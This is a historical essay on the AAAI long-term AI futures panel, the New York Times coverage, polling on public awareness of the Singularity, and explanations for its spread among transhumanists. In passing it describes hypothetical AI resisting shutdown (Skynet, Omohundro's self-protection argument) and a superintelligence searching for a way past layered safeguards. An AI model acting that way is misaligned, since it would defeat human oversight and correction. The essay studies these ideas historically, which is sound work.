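The panel did find some of those problems serious. Members worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn about its victims and act in secret, and they wanted work on defences before anyone tried it. They recommended research on privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between automatic and human control. Waltz's group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unexpected harm, and how people would respond to machines that seemed to care about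 them but felt nothing.

The report also recommended research on how to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's behaviour. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on the likelihood and risks of its different kinds. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public. If nobody had yet defined the event properly or studied its probability, the panel had little basis for telling people it was unlikely. A defender could answer that researchers who saw every day how limited their systems were did not need a precise definition to doubt that one would soon run out of control.

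More importantly, the report contains no answer to the argument about goals. Horvitz and Selman associated the hopeful view with Kurzweil and the fearful one with "popular novels and movies". They did not discuss Bostrom's paperclip maker or Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources. The panel may have discussed such arguments in private, but its report does not explain why members found them unconvincing.

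### The front page of *The New York Times*

The panel reported to other AI researchers first. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) advertised an hour-long session on 15 July at the field's main international conference, held that year in Pasadena. On 26 July, *The New York Times* ran John Markoff's account of the Asilomar meeting on its front page, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

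Markoff opened with a robot that could find electrical outlets and recharge itself, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and military drones that came close to killing on their own. He wrote that researchers were debating whether to limit work that might lead to a loss of human control. Further down, he reported that they generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about jobs, crime and autonomous weapons. The text was fairly accurate, but the headline gave the impression that the scientists shared the fear they had met to assess. Their own sceptical report came out the following month and reached far fewer people.

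Horvitz told Markoff that the association had needed to make a statement because technologists and worried members of the public were becoming more vocal. Like Zorpette, he compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. Mitchell said he had gone to Asilomar thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. The meeting made him want to speak out more, especially about the huge amounts of data that organisations collect on people's private lives.

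The most surprising reaction came from McAllester, who led the group on control. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, reported a conversation with him in the post *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not commit himself to a date, but said that the Singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly in an "AI chain reaction". This was very like Good's explosion, which shows how much disagreement the phrase "overall skepticism" could cover. Fortnow himself thought that the *Times* story read like bad science fiction, that people reason in ways no computer can, and that there would never be a Singularity.

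The Singularity Institute's circle seems to have paid little attention to the report. Some readers of Yudkowsky's blogs missed it when it came out, and one who found it later complained that the panel had published nothing to justify its position. Hibbard, who had criticised the institute in 2003, also criticised the panel. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he wrote that the panel, like Kurzweil and Lanier, was soothing the public about a real danger.

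### Whether researchers had heard the argument before

Many leading researchers had heard of the Singularity well before 2008. Minsky had spoken at two Extropian conferences in the 1990s, and Thrun, Norvig and Brooks had all appeared at Summits. Brooks asked in *Viewpoint* (2000) whether robots would rise up and demand their rights, and Kurzweil responded in *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002) to Brooks's doubts about the Singularity's date. Some researchers had also worked on keeping machines safe. In 1994 Oren Etzioni, later a member of the panel, and Daniel Weld called on colleagues to build software agents that would obey a version of Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm people.

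AI researchers mostly knew Kurzweil's version of the idea. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book. He allowed that superintelligent AI and uploaded minds might exist within a century, but thought them less likely than many nerds supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease. Horvitz and Selman mentioned the same book and its forthcoming film when they explained why some members felt that the public wanted an answer. The profession had therefore rejected a promise of immortality and fears drawn from films, but had hardly begun to consider the argument that a well-meaning team might give a machine the wrong goal.

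A few researchers were frightened anyway. In the undated essay *What about the Singularity?*, Benjamin Kuipers imagined his laboratory building a human-level AI at noon one Friday and going out to celebrate, leaving the computers on. He thought electronic hardware might run such a mind between a million and a hundred million times faster than a brain. At the lower speed, the AI would have the equivalent of nearly 8,000 years to think before anyone came back on Monday morning.

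### What the scepticism rested on

The panel's one good piece of evidence was its own field's record. After fifty years of research, machines could not reliably recognise objects or follow a conversation, and earlier promises of human-level AI had failed. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call Rees's similar doubts of 2003 "perfectly reasonable", because nobody then had the formal theory or the observations to support such large claims.

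A book on the Singularity reprinted the report as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), with replies from Itamar Arel and Vinge. Arel, an AI researcher who had spoken at the 2009 Summit, objected that slow progress in the past is weak evidence about the future of a field that might be one discovery away from moving quickly. He read the report as an expression of the field's disappointment, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He named deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, as a promising approach, and it began to transform the field that same year. Vinge was much friendlier to the panel and mainly praised its support for collaboration between people and machines.

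In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk he gave about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no urgent need for action, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and members found them too alarmist. By the time of the talk, he and a good fraction of his colleagues had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Deep learning had worked once researchers had vastly more data and computing power, which Selman took as support for Moravec's emphasis on hardware. He added that the field had not predicted this success and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

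Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, uses the panel as an example of outright denial of AI risk. He suggests that sceptics in general may not know the literature, or may have careers that depend on unrestricted research. Those explanations are plausible, but "denial" is too strong a word for a panel that asked for research on the possibility it doubted. The AAAI's website still offers only the panel's interim report and some slides. Horvitz continued to pursue the subject and launched a long-running programme of reviews at Stanford. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he traces that programme back to the panel.

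As of late 2026, the panel's expectation of gradual progress looks badly mistaken, because AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. There has been no full intelligence explosion or large-scale loss of control, but the field's slow progress in the past is no longer a reason to think either is unlikely.

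## How many people had heard of it

By 2009 many leading AI researchers had at least heard of the Singularity. It is much harder to tell how many other people had, because nobody in the 1990s or 2000s seems to have asked a representative sample of the public whether they knew the word, or whether they thought a superintelligent machine might end human life. The available evidence is indirect and mostly weak.

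### The groups beside the mass readership

The groups that regularly discussed the idea had hundreds or thousands of members, while Joy's article and Kurzweil's books were available to a mass audience.

| Audience | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *Extropy* magazine | mid-1990s | several thousand subscribers |
| Extropy Institute | March 1995 | about 360 paid-up members |
| Extropians' list | early 1995 | about 500 readers |
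| Extropians' list | 1996 to about 2003 | about 2,000 people who posted |
| SL4 chat room | 2002 | a dozen or more people at any hour |
| World Transhumanist Association | 2002 | 1,500 members |
| World Transhumanist Association | 2007 | about 5,000 members |
| Singularity Summit | 2006 | 1,300 to 1,800 people |
| Singularity Summit | 2009 | more than 800 people |
| Overcoming Bias | early version | 21 contributors, readership unknown |
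| LessWrong | 2009 | 166 survey respondents, readership unknown |
| *Wired*, which printed Joy's article | 2000 | several hundred thousand copies a month |
| Kurzweil's books | 1999 and 2005 | best-sellers, no reliable public sales figures |

Adding up the rows would count many people more than once, since a keen Extropian might have subscribed to the magazine, read the list, joined the association and gone to a Summit. It would also leave out many people who only read the lists and blogs, since the figure of 2,000 from *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes only people who posted.

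If these groups had 20,000 members and regular readers between them around 2000, all of them adult Americans, which is probably generous, a random sample of 1,500 from the country's roughly 210 million adults would have included one of them about once in every seven polls. Half a million readers of *Wired* would have accounted for three or four people per poll. An ordinary opinion poll could therefore hardly have detected either audience, even with a perfectly worded question.

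The *Wired* figure also needs care. It counts copies sold, and not everyone who bought the April 2000 issue finished a very long article.

### What the pollsters asked

In the spring of 1999 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,546 adults what they expected of the next half-century. Its report, *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999), gives a margin of error of three percentage points. More than half thought an epidemic worse than AIDS was at least likely. Thirty-seven percent expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and nearly as many expected an asteroid to hit the Earth. Forty-four percent thought Jesus Christ would probably return by 2050. The published results cover cures for cancer, human cloning and a landing on Mars, but not intelligent machines.

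Two of the questions came fairly close. Pew Research Center found that 55 percent of the public thought growing reliance on technology was good because it was convenient, while 39 percent thought it was bad because people would become too dependent and life too complicated. A third of white respondents and just over half of black respondents saw the pace of technological change as a major danger to the country. That fear is close to the oldest meaning of "the Singularity", change too fast for people to keep up with, but someone could have it without ever thinking about a machine more intelligent than a person.

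The computer problem people worried about in 1999 was the Y2K bug, a fault that would make old programs misread the date. Only 16 percent of respondents said they were worried about the coming year, and 43 percent of those named the bug, or about 7 percent of the public. The survey also suggests how the average American might have received Kurzweil's promise of a very long life. Sixty-two percent said they would rather not live another 100 years, even if it were possible.

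When pollsters asked about machines, they usually asked about jobs. In 1965 the Harris polling firm found that 8 percent of Americans felt threatened by automation at work, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. The US National Science Foundation asked the public eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether they agreed that computers and factory automation "will create more jobs than they will eliminate". *Trend across time*, by GovAI, a research group that began at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reproduces the question and notes that it gave no time frame. Respondents who disagreed may have been thinking of immediate job losses at local factories.

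Pew asked about the future again in April 2010, in a survey of 1,546 adults conducted with *Smithsonian* magazine. Pew Research Center's *Science, Technology and the Environment* (2010) reports that 81 percent thought computers would definitely or probably be able to converse just like humans by 2050. By comparison, 71 percent expected a cure for cancer, and 42 percent expected scientists to be able to read minds with brain scans.

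Kurzweil used the same conversation test to date human-level AI. Four in five Americans accepted the milestone, though not necessarily his date of 2029, at a time when many experts thought it was a long way off. But the question did not mention a machine that surpasses people, so respondents may have pictured only a very good telephone assistant, and they could expect the machine without having heard why it might be dangerous. Pew Research Center's *Public Sees a Future Full of Promise and Peril* (2010) again described familiar dangers: a world war (58 percent), nuclear terrorism (53 percent) and an energy crisis (72 percent).

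IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, was far better known than any of the people who argued about superintelligence. According to Foresight Institute's *Deep Blue leaves an indelible impression* (2000), about half of the people in a survey by the firm Marketing Evaluation recognised its name three years after the match, which made it about as well known as the actress Carmen Electra and slightly better known than the talk-show host Larry King. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and people could know that it had won without having any opinion about what more general machines might do. In 2011, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 22 percent of Americans had heard a lot about it and another 35 percent had heard a little.

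Pollsters asked better questions after the 2000s. In 2015 the Monmouth University Poll found that 70 percent of Americans had heard the term "artificial intelligence", and that 12 percent had heard a lot about recent developments in it. If three in ten had not heard of AI by then, the share who could have explained an intelligence explosion ten years earlier must have been very small. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey, released in March 2016, in which 36 percent of the British public said AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had publicly warned about the danger by then, so the figure can't be projected back to the 2000s.

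### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Newspapers can partly fill the gap, because their old issues survive. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined everything *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million articles. Ethan Fast was at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz was the Microsoft researcher who had set up the AAAI panel. They worked as follows:

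1. They picked out every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all.
2. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph and rate how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future.
3. The workers also ticked any of a list of hopes and concerns that they found in it. The list included loss of control, a good Singularity and a bad one.
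4. Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern as present if even one of the three workers had ticked it.
5. They then calculated what share of each year's AI articles contained it.

They chose the lenient rule in the fourth step because many of the concerns were rare. To test it, they themselves checked the paragraphs about military uses of AI. Accepting a single vote caught every relevant paragraph that any worker had found, but about one in five of the accepted paragraphs was not relevant. Requiring two votes removed these mistakes but also lost 41 percent of the relevant paragraphs.

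Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year, in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles annually. They did not give separate totals for the 1990s and 2000s. But AI coverage overall was at its lowest in 1995 and did not take off until late 2009, and the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in the most recent years studied as in the 1980s. Most of the 231 mentions therefore probably came after 2009, and a regular reader in the 1990s might have gone months without seeing one.

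Their example of the concern from the 2000s is John Markoff's front-page story of July 2009 about the Asilomar meeting. They noted that AI coverage rose after that story and a revival of neural networks, but they did not settle on a cause. The revival is the more likely cause, since one article can hardly explain a rise that lasted for years.

Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The subjects that the newspaper's index linked with AI were mostly harmless. They included chess, Mars and computer games in the late 1990s, and drones, robot vacuum cleaners, nanotechnology and longevity in the early 2000s. Kurzweil was also interested in the last two. In the published selection of these subjects, "doomsday" appears only for 2010 to 2015.

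These counts are the best available evidence of what the general press printed, but they may be too low or too high. The study would have missed any paragraph about the Singularity that used none of the three search terms. The workers' instructions used Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, as an example of loss of control, so workers could have counted a passing joke about a film as a concern. The *Times* also had more educated readers than most newspapers. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in comments on the discussion site Reddit, but only from 2010 onwards, so this doesn't show whether the newspaper reflected public opinion before then.

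### Counting words and searches

Search records and word counts are poor evidence of how many people had heard of the Singularity or superintelligence risk. Google's public search statistics begin in 2004, eleven years after Vinge's essay, and show only how popular a search was relative to its own peak, not how many people made it. Google also counts phrases in millions of scanned books, but these counts don't account for readership, so a best-seller by Kurzweil counts as one book, the same as a technical report that sold fifty copies.

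The choice of phrase is another problem. "Singularity" on its own also picks up writing about black holes and mathematics. "Technological singularity" avoids this, but most enthusiasts just wrote "the Singularity", and someone worried about superintelligence might have used neither. A rising curve for the longer phrase would show that more authors were using it, but they could include critics mocking the idea.

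### Skynet and the Matrix

Far more people saw dangerous machines in films than read about them in any of these publications. The plot was already old by the early 1980s, when Time's essay *The Mind in the Machine* complained that science-fiction writers kept telling the same paradoxical story, in which robots and computers inevitably end up ruling everyone and yet "a man can beat them every time".

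*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels follow this pattern closely. Skynet is a military computer that turns on humanity and starts a nuclear war, and the survivors fight its robots with guns. *Terminator 2* (1991) comes close to the arguments of Good and Omohundro. Skynet learns at a "geometric rate", becomes self-aware within weeks, and attacks when its frightened operators try to switch it off. Tens of millions of people saw a machine suddenly become more capable and resist shutdown years before Yudkowsky wrote about either. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won, and they keep people in a simulated world while drawing energy from their bodies. Vinge had suggested in 1993 that a superhuman civilisation might similarly use minds of human ability as components.

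The films did not explain why a machine built by careful people might do such things. Skynet becomes conscious and then treats humanity as its enemy, as a person might. Viewers would not have learned that a machine could kill people while pursuing a goal as dull as making paperclips, or that its designers could cause this by mistake. Skynet also does not redesign itself into something no human could outwit, because the heroes have to be able to win. Keeping computers away from the missiles, the precaution a viewer might take from the films, would not have helped against the machine that Bostrom described.

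This familiarity may also have made the real argument easier to dismiss. Fast and Horvitz found that the link between AI and science fiction in the *Times* was strongest in the early 1990s, when Vinge was writing his essay. Journalists and bloggers mentioned *The Terminator* when they wrote about Joy or the Summits, and the AAAI panel's chairs attributed the fearful view to popular novels and films. No survey from the period shows whether people who had seen these films worried more or less about AI than people who had not.

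### The same question in 2026

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 percent, while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

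In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That reads a little too much into the answers, because a person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. Roser himself warns that small changes of wording can shift results substantially. When the same poll asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans who use AI to do harm, and 33 percent chose AI agents that act on their own.

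The second figure is closer to superintelligence risk as Vinge and Bostrom understood it. A third of American adults is roughly 90 million people, while the largest transhumanist organisation had about 5,000 members worldwide in 2007. The two numbers measure different things, since someone could be worried in 2026 without having joined an organisation. Without a poll from 1999 or 2009, nobody can say how much of the concern is new.

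## Why the idea spread in these groups: rival explanations

The few thousand people who regularly discussed superintelligence before 2009 were mostly young men with a background in computing or science. Some scholars attribute their interest to religious longing, and others to the politics of the early internet or the legacy of eugenics. Participants usually say that the argument was good and that hardly anyone outside their mailing lists would discuss it. More than one of these explanations may be true, since people can accept a sound argument for bad reasons. But they imply different answers about who took up the idea, when enthusiasm gave way to concern, and why some members never became worried.

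### A secular apocalypse

Critics have long mocked the Singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", after the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful out of the world before its final troubles. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, who were dissatisfied with mortal bodies and expected evolution, rather than God, to bring about a world where people would live on as minds in computers.

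Hughes made a similar comparison about the Extropians. On 6 January 2002 he invited the list to comment on a draft essay about transhumanist politics, which traced the Singularity to a "transcultural millenarian impulse", an ancient hope that a perfect world will suddenly replace this one. Yudkowsky objected that the paper Hughes cited for this mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence. People had always wanted to fly and told stories about it, he wrote, but belief in winged angels did not keep the Wright brothers on the ground. He thought critics had to address the technical arguments before attributing belief in the Singularity to religious fervour.

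By March, Hughes had revised the essay. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) granted that belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among movements of this kind. He now wrote that its popularity "also" came from the appeal of apocalypse and redemption, though he still called it a "techno-Rapture". This claim is more modest than his earlier one and easier to defend. Yudkowsky was right that a forecast can resemble a religion and still be true, but Hughes could accept that and still ask why the forecast attracted people. Vinge himself had suspected in 1998 that inner needs had drawn him to the subject.

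Scholars disagree about how far transhumanism resembles a religion. Horváth and Lovász (2026) argue for treating it as one in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*. They follow the psychologist William James, who defined religion by individual experience rather than by churches and theology. They ask whether video conferencing might be an early transhumanist ritual, because it lets people leave their bodies behind. A definition that broad can't explain why a few programmers took up the idea of superintelligence while most people who make video calls did not.

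Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that in most stories about superintelligence, readers can replace the word with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This is true of some of Kurzweil's promises, but not of Omohundro's 2007 argument about self-protection, because a deity has no need to keep spare copies of itself or to compete for energy.

Evidence from members' own beliefs that the Singularity served as a substitute for religion is mixed. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey, about two-thirds of respondents called themselves atheists, agnostics or other non-believers, and only 8 percent were Christians. This fits the explanation, since a substitute for religion should appeal most to people who lack one. But fewer than a third of respondents expected an abrupt, worldwide change by 2040, so most of the non-believers did not expect one.

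The religious explanation also accounts better for hope than for fear. Kurzweil offered readers a chance to live forever, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker kills everybody, including those who foresaw the danger. Prophecies usually contain destruction as well as paradise, but if the religious explanation fits both moods equally well, it can't explain why one replaced the other.

### Libertarians on the internet

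Hughes's other explanation was political. Hughes wrote that transhumanism had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and generally shared its militant libertarianism. The Singularity appealed to people who distrusted governments because nobody had to organise politically to bring it about. Hughes added that it would raise up a technically skilled elite while probably wiping out everybody else.

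The list's 2002 polls support his description of the members, since most respondents were libertarians or anarchists. More had denied two years earlier that his philosophy was libertarian, but Hughes pointed out that the reading list More attached to it still favoured free-market writers such as Friedrich Hayek and David Friedman. In *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), a blog exchange with a critic, even a defender of transhumanism agreed that libertarian ideologues were common in the movement and that transhumanists underestimated how much of the new technology would come from ordinary companies, universities and governments.

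Sandberg had suggested a reason for this in 1994, in a passage that Hughes quotes. He thought transhumanist ideas could combine with many kinds of politics, but that libertarian transhumanists had organised best. People who encountered transhumanism online therefore mostly encountered their version. If Sandberg was right, libertarians helped the idea spread by running a magazine, an institute and a mailing list, whether or not their politics made it easier to believe.

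Yudkowsky rejected the claim that the Singularity required no collective action, asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He named Goertzel and Broderick as progressives who shared his interest in the Singularity, and could think of only two people who had planned to survive it by keeping ahead of everyone else. He also recalled a debate on the list about defences against self-copying nanomachines, in which he believed he had been the most worried participant. His examples show that Hughes overgeneralised, but they don't refute the polls, and Yudkowsky himself said that the people most interested in the Singularity were a separate group from the Extropians.

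The political theorist Apolline Taillandier makes finer distinctions. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three pictures of the future, each with its own liberal idea of how change happens:

- **Promethean:** individuals use technology to remake themselves without limit.
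- **Spontaneous:** markets bring together knowledge that no planner could have, and the future emerges from them.
- **Scalar:** people rationally add up everyone's interests over very long periods.

More's principle of self-transformation fits the Promethean picture, and Bostrom's work on existential risk fits the scalar one. Taillandier calls these ideas "partly conflicting", which may help explain who became worried. Someone who hopes to become superhuman will see AI as a way to do so, and someone who trusts markets will expect competitors to keep any one machine in check. But for someone who adds up the interests of all future people, extinction is far worse than almost anything else, even if it is unlikely. In a related essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier describes how transhumanist visions of the future came to include protecting intelligence and civilisation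 from existential risk.

### Was the turn to safety a strategy?

Calculations about very long futures could lead people who wanted the greatest total well-being to favour haste at first and then caution. In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional human lives, counting simulated people. This was a reason to hurry, but Bostrom concluded that safety mattered more than speed, because a disaster could prevent colonisation altogether. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth about as much as starting ten million years earlier.

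Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, is more suspicious of this paper. She argues that transhumanists began to emphasise danger to make their project respectable. In 2002 Hughes had advised them to promise safety and fairness in order to attract more support. By admitting the dangers first, they could disarm their critics and still call for the same technologies. Gleiberman calls this tactic "inoculation". She also quotes a 2002 appeal from the Singularity Institute, which asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else.

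Her account fits Bostrom fairly well. He openly wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously, and he wrote about the dangers of superintelligence while still hoping that someone would build a friendly one. It fits Yudkowsky badly, since he started writing about Friendly AI in 2000, before Hughes gave his advice. Nor does Yudkowsky now seem to be seeking support for building a superintelligence. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules.

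### Eugenics and "TESCREAL"

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the movement back to eugenics. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they grouped seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe. "Rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

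Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries ranked people by supposed intelligence and wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity could transcend itself.
3. The Extropians and their successors kept the goal of superior beings and the high regard for IQ, but relied on new technology.
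4. People from these circles went on to promote, fund and build AGI, which they expected to bring either utopia or extinction.

Good historical evidence supports an early link between eugenics and fear of extinction. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) quotes Huxley's 1936 warning that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself." Other British eugenicists feared that civilisation would collapse because the poor had more children than the rich. But Harper also calls it "rather hyperbolic" of Torres to write that Bostrom's philosophy contained the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe.

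The Extropians' own archive contained more damaging material. In 1996 Bostrom, then a postgraduate student in London, sent the list an email that, as Grba describes it, used a racial slur and argued that white people were more intelligent than black people. On 9 January 2023, in *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom wrote that he had heard someone was searching the archive for embarrassing messages. He called the email disgusting, and wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now" and that he had apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it.

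Grba objects that Bostrom's apology failed to withdraw his claim about race and intelligence and partly defended eugenics. The apology is more mixed than this suggests. Bostrom rejected the email "utterly", but he did not say whether genes contribute to differences between groups, writing only that it was not his field and that he would leave the question to others. He did not support eugenics in the usual sense of the term, though he favoured wide choice for parents who use genetic screening, including for some enhancements. That August, after an investigation, Oxford told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

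Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* noted that critics had called Nick Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures" eugenicist. Bostrom used that phrase in his 2002 paper on existential risks for the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He listed it as a risk, but thought the process was so slow that other developments would overtake it.

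The email shows that a member could post a racist claim to the list and still launch a new organisation there within two years. Such messages probably drove some readers away, which may be one reason the membership was so narrow. But the messages don't show that views about race led anyone to expect superintelligence. Good and Vinge compared machines with humanity as a whole, and their arguments don't depend on ranking people.

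IQ more plausibly influenced how members imagined superintelligence. People who measured minds on a single scale could easily picture a machine further along it. This habit has lasted. For example, participants in a discussion covered by Mindplex cited a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) adopt Gebru and Torres's account and look for its effects in current research. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. But the models had to put each paper in one category, and the definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination while the definition of "AI safety" did not. The method would therefore have produced some of this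 gap even if the two fields had been on good terms. The figures are also poor evidence about why people joined a mailing list in the 1990s.

Another objection is that the acronym joins people who disagreed with one another. Torres has conceded a similar point about the study of existential risk in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), which describes the field's first wave as transhumanist and techno-utopian but warns that its waves are not cohesive social groups. Any long genealogy also depends on which ancestors the writer picks. In his 2005 history, Bostrom traced transhumanism to Francis Bacon, Isaac Newton and Immanuel Kant. A critic can trace it to the eugenicists through equally real connections, but neither genealogy settles whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

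### What the participants say

Insiders mostly tell the history as a series of arguments, as Luke Muehlhauser did in his 2012 timeline. In this account the idea spread because it was sound, and it spread on mailing lists because universities had no department for it. Bostrom made the second point even while disowning his email. He remembered the list as full of "silly, mistaken, or outright offensive stuff", but useful at the time because people around the world could have freewheeling conversations there. Natasha Vita-More, an early member who is married to Max More, recalls in *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, that almost nobody else was thinking about such things.

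In the same episode, the couple recall that Yudkowsky, then 15 or 16, wrote to the list in the middle of the night because his parents could not know he was on it. When he visited them in California, he wore Orthodox Jewish dress, and they thought he was desperate to get away from that environment. Supporters of the religious explanation could say that he replaced one faith with another. An insider could answer that the list was the only place where a teenager who had left school could argue with professors. The story fits both explanations, and the couple told it about thirty years later.

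The lack of an academic home is weak evidence that the argument was good, because universities also reject bad ideas, such as perpetual-motion machines. In the 1990s, most members passed on a hopeful version of the idea, before Yudkowsky or Bostrom had worked out in detail why a superintelligence might be dangerous. The quality of their argument therefore can't explain why people took up the hopeful version.

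### Comparing the predictions

| Explanation | Who should take up the idea | When concern should replace enthusiasm | Why some should never worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | People who want a substitute for faith | At no particular time | They expect to be among the saved |
| Political | Libertarians in computing | When people with other politics join, or leaders want respectability | They trust markets and individuals |
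| Eugenic | People who rank minds by intelligence | At no particular time | They welcome superior successors |
| Insiders' | Anyone who meets the argument and can follow it | When someone works out how an AI's goals could go wrong | They reject one of the premises |

The political explanation best accounts for who joined the early list. It accounts less well for the World Transhumanist Association, where the left outnumbered libertarians, although members of both groups were used to discussing technology online. The insiders' explanation best accounts for the timing, since Yudkowsky changed his mind while trying to specify a safe machine. In *The Last Invention*, Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, half-jokingly suggests that age is another cause. He wanted to speed up AI from about age 16 to 19, and compares this to his "emo phase". Yudkowsky's history also fits this explanation,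 but More was still an optimist decades after founding *Extropy*.

Torres and Leahy agree about little else, but both think that today's AI enthusiasts and pessimists share an origin. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, treats this as the key to understanding the two camps, and Leahy traces both to the Extropians. But a shared origin can't explain why the camps now disagree. More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had read the same mailing list for years when they met online in January 2026 to debate AI. Mindplex, whose writer sides with the optimists, reports that Vita-More told the others they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned."

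More's main argument in the debate was that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help prevent it. Yudkowsky had used the same argument for haste in 2000. It is strongest if only people now living count, because they face near-certain death without a cure and might reasonably accept a considerable risk to get one. Taking that risk would also endanger all future generations, who could wait for a slower and safer cure, so the argument is weaker for someone who counts them too.

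The optimists also doubted that humans and superintelligence would remain separate. In The Last Invention, More and Vita-More recall that the Extropians decided early on to integrate with AI instead of fighting it. In 2026 participants again proposed enhancing human brains, and Yudkowsky was sceptical, as he had been before. As with Kurzweil's timetable, this would work only if the merger came before superintelligence.

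Yudkowsky's opponents preferred several imperfect safeguards to his demand for perfect safety. They compared the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If each of three safeguards independently stopped nine failures in ten, only one failure in a thousand would get past all three. But a superintelligence might search for a way past all three, and then their failures would no longer be independent. People who expect to survive the first failure and repair the safeguards can accept the risk more easily than people who expect it to kill everyone.
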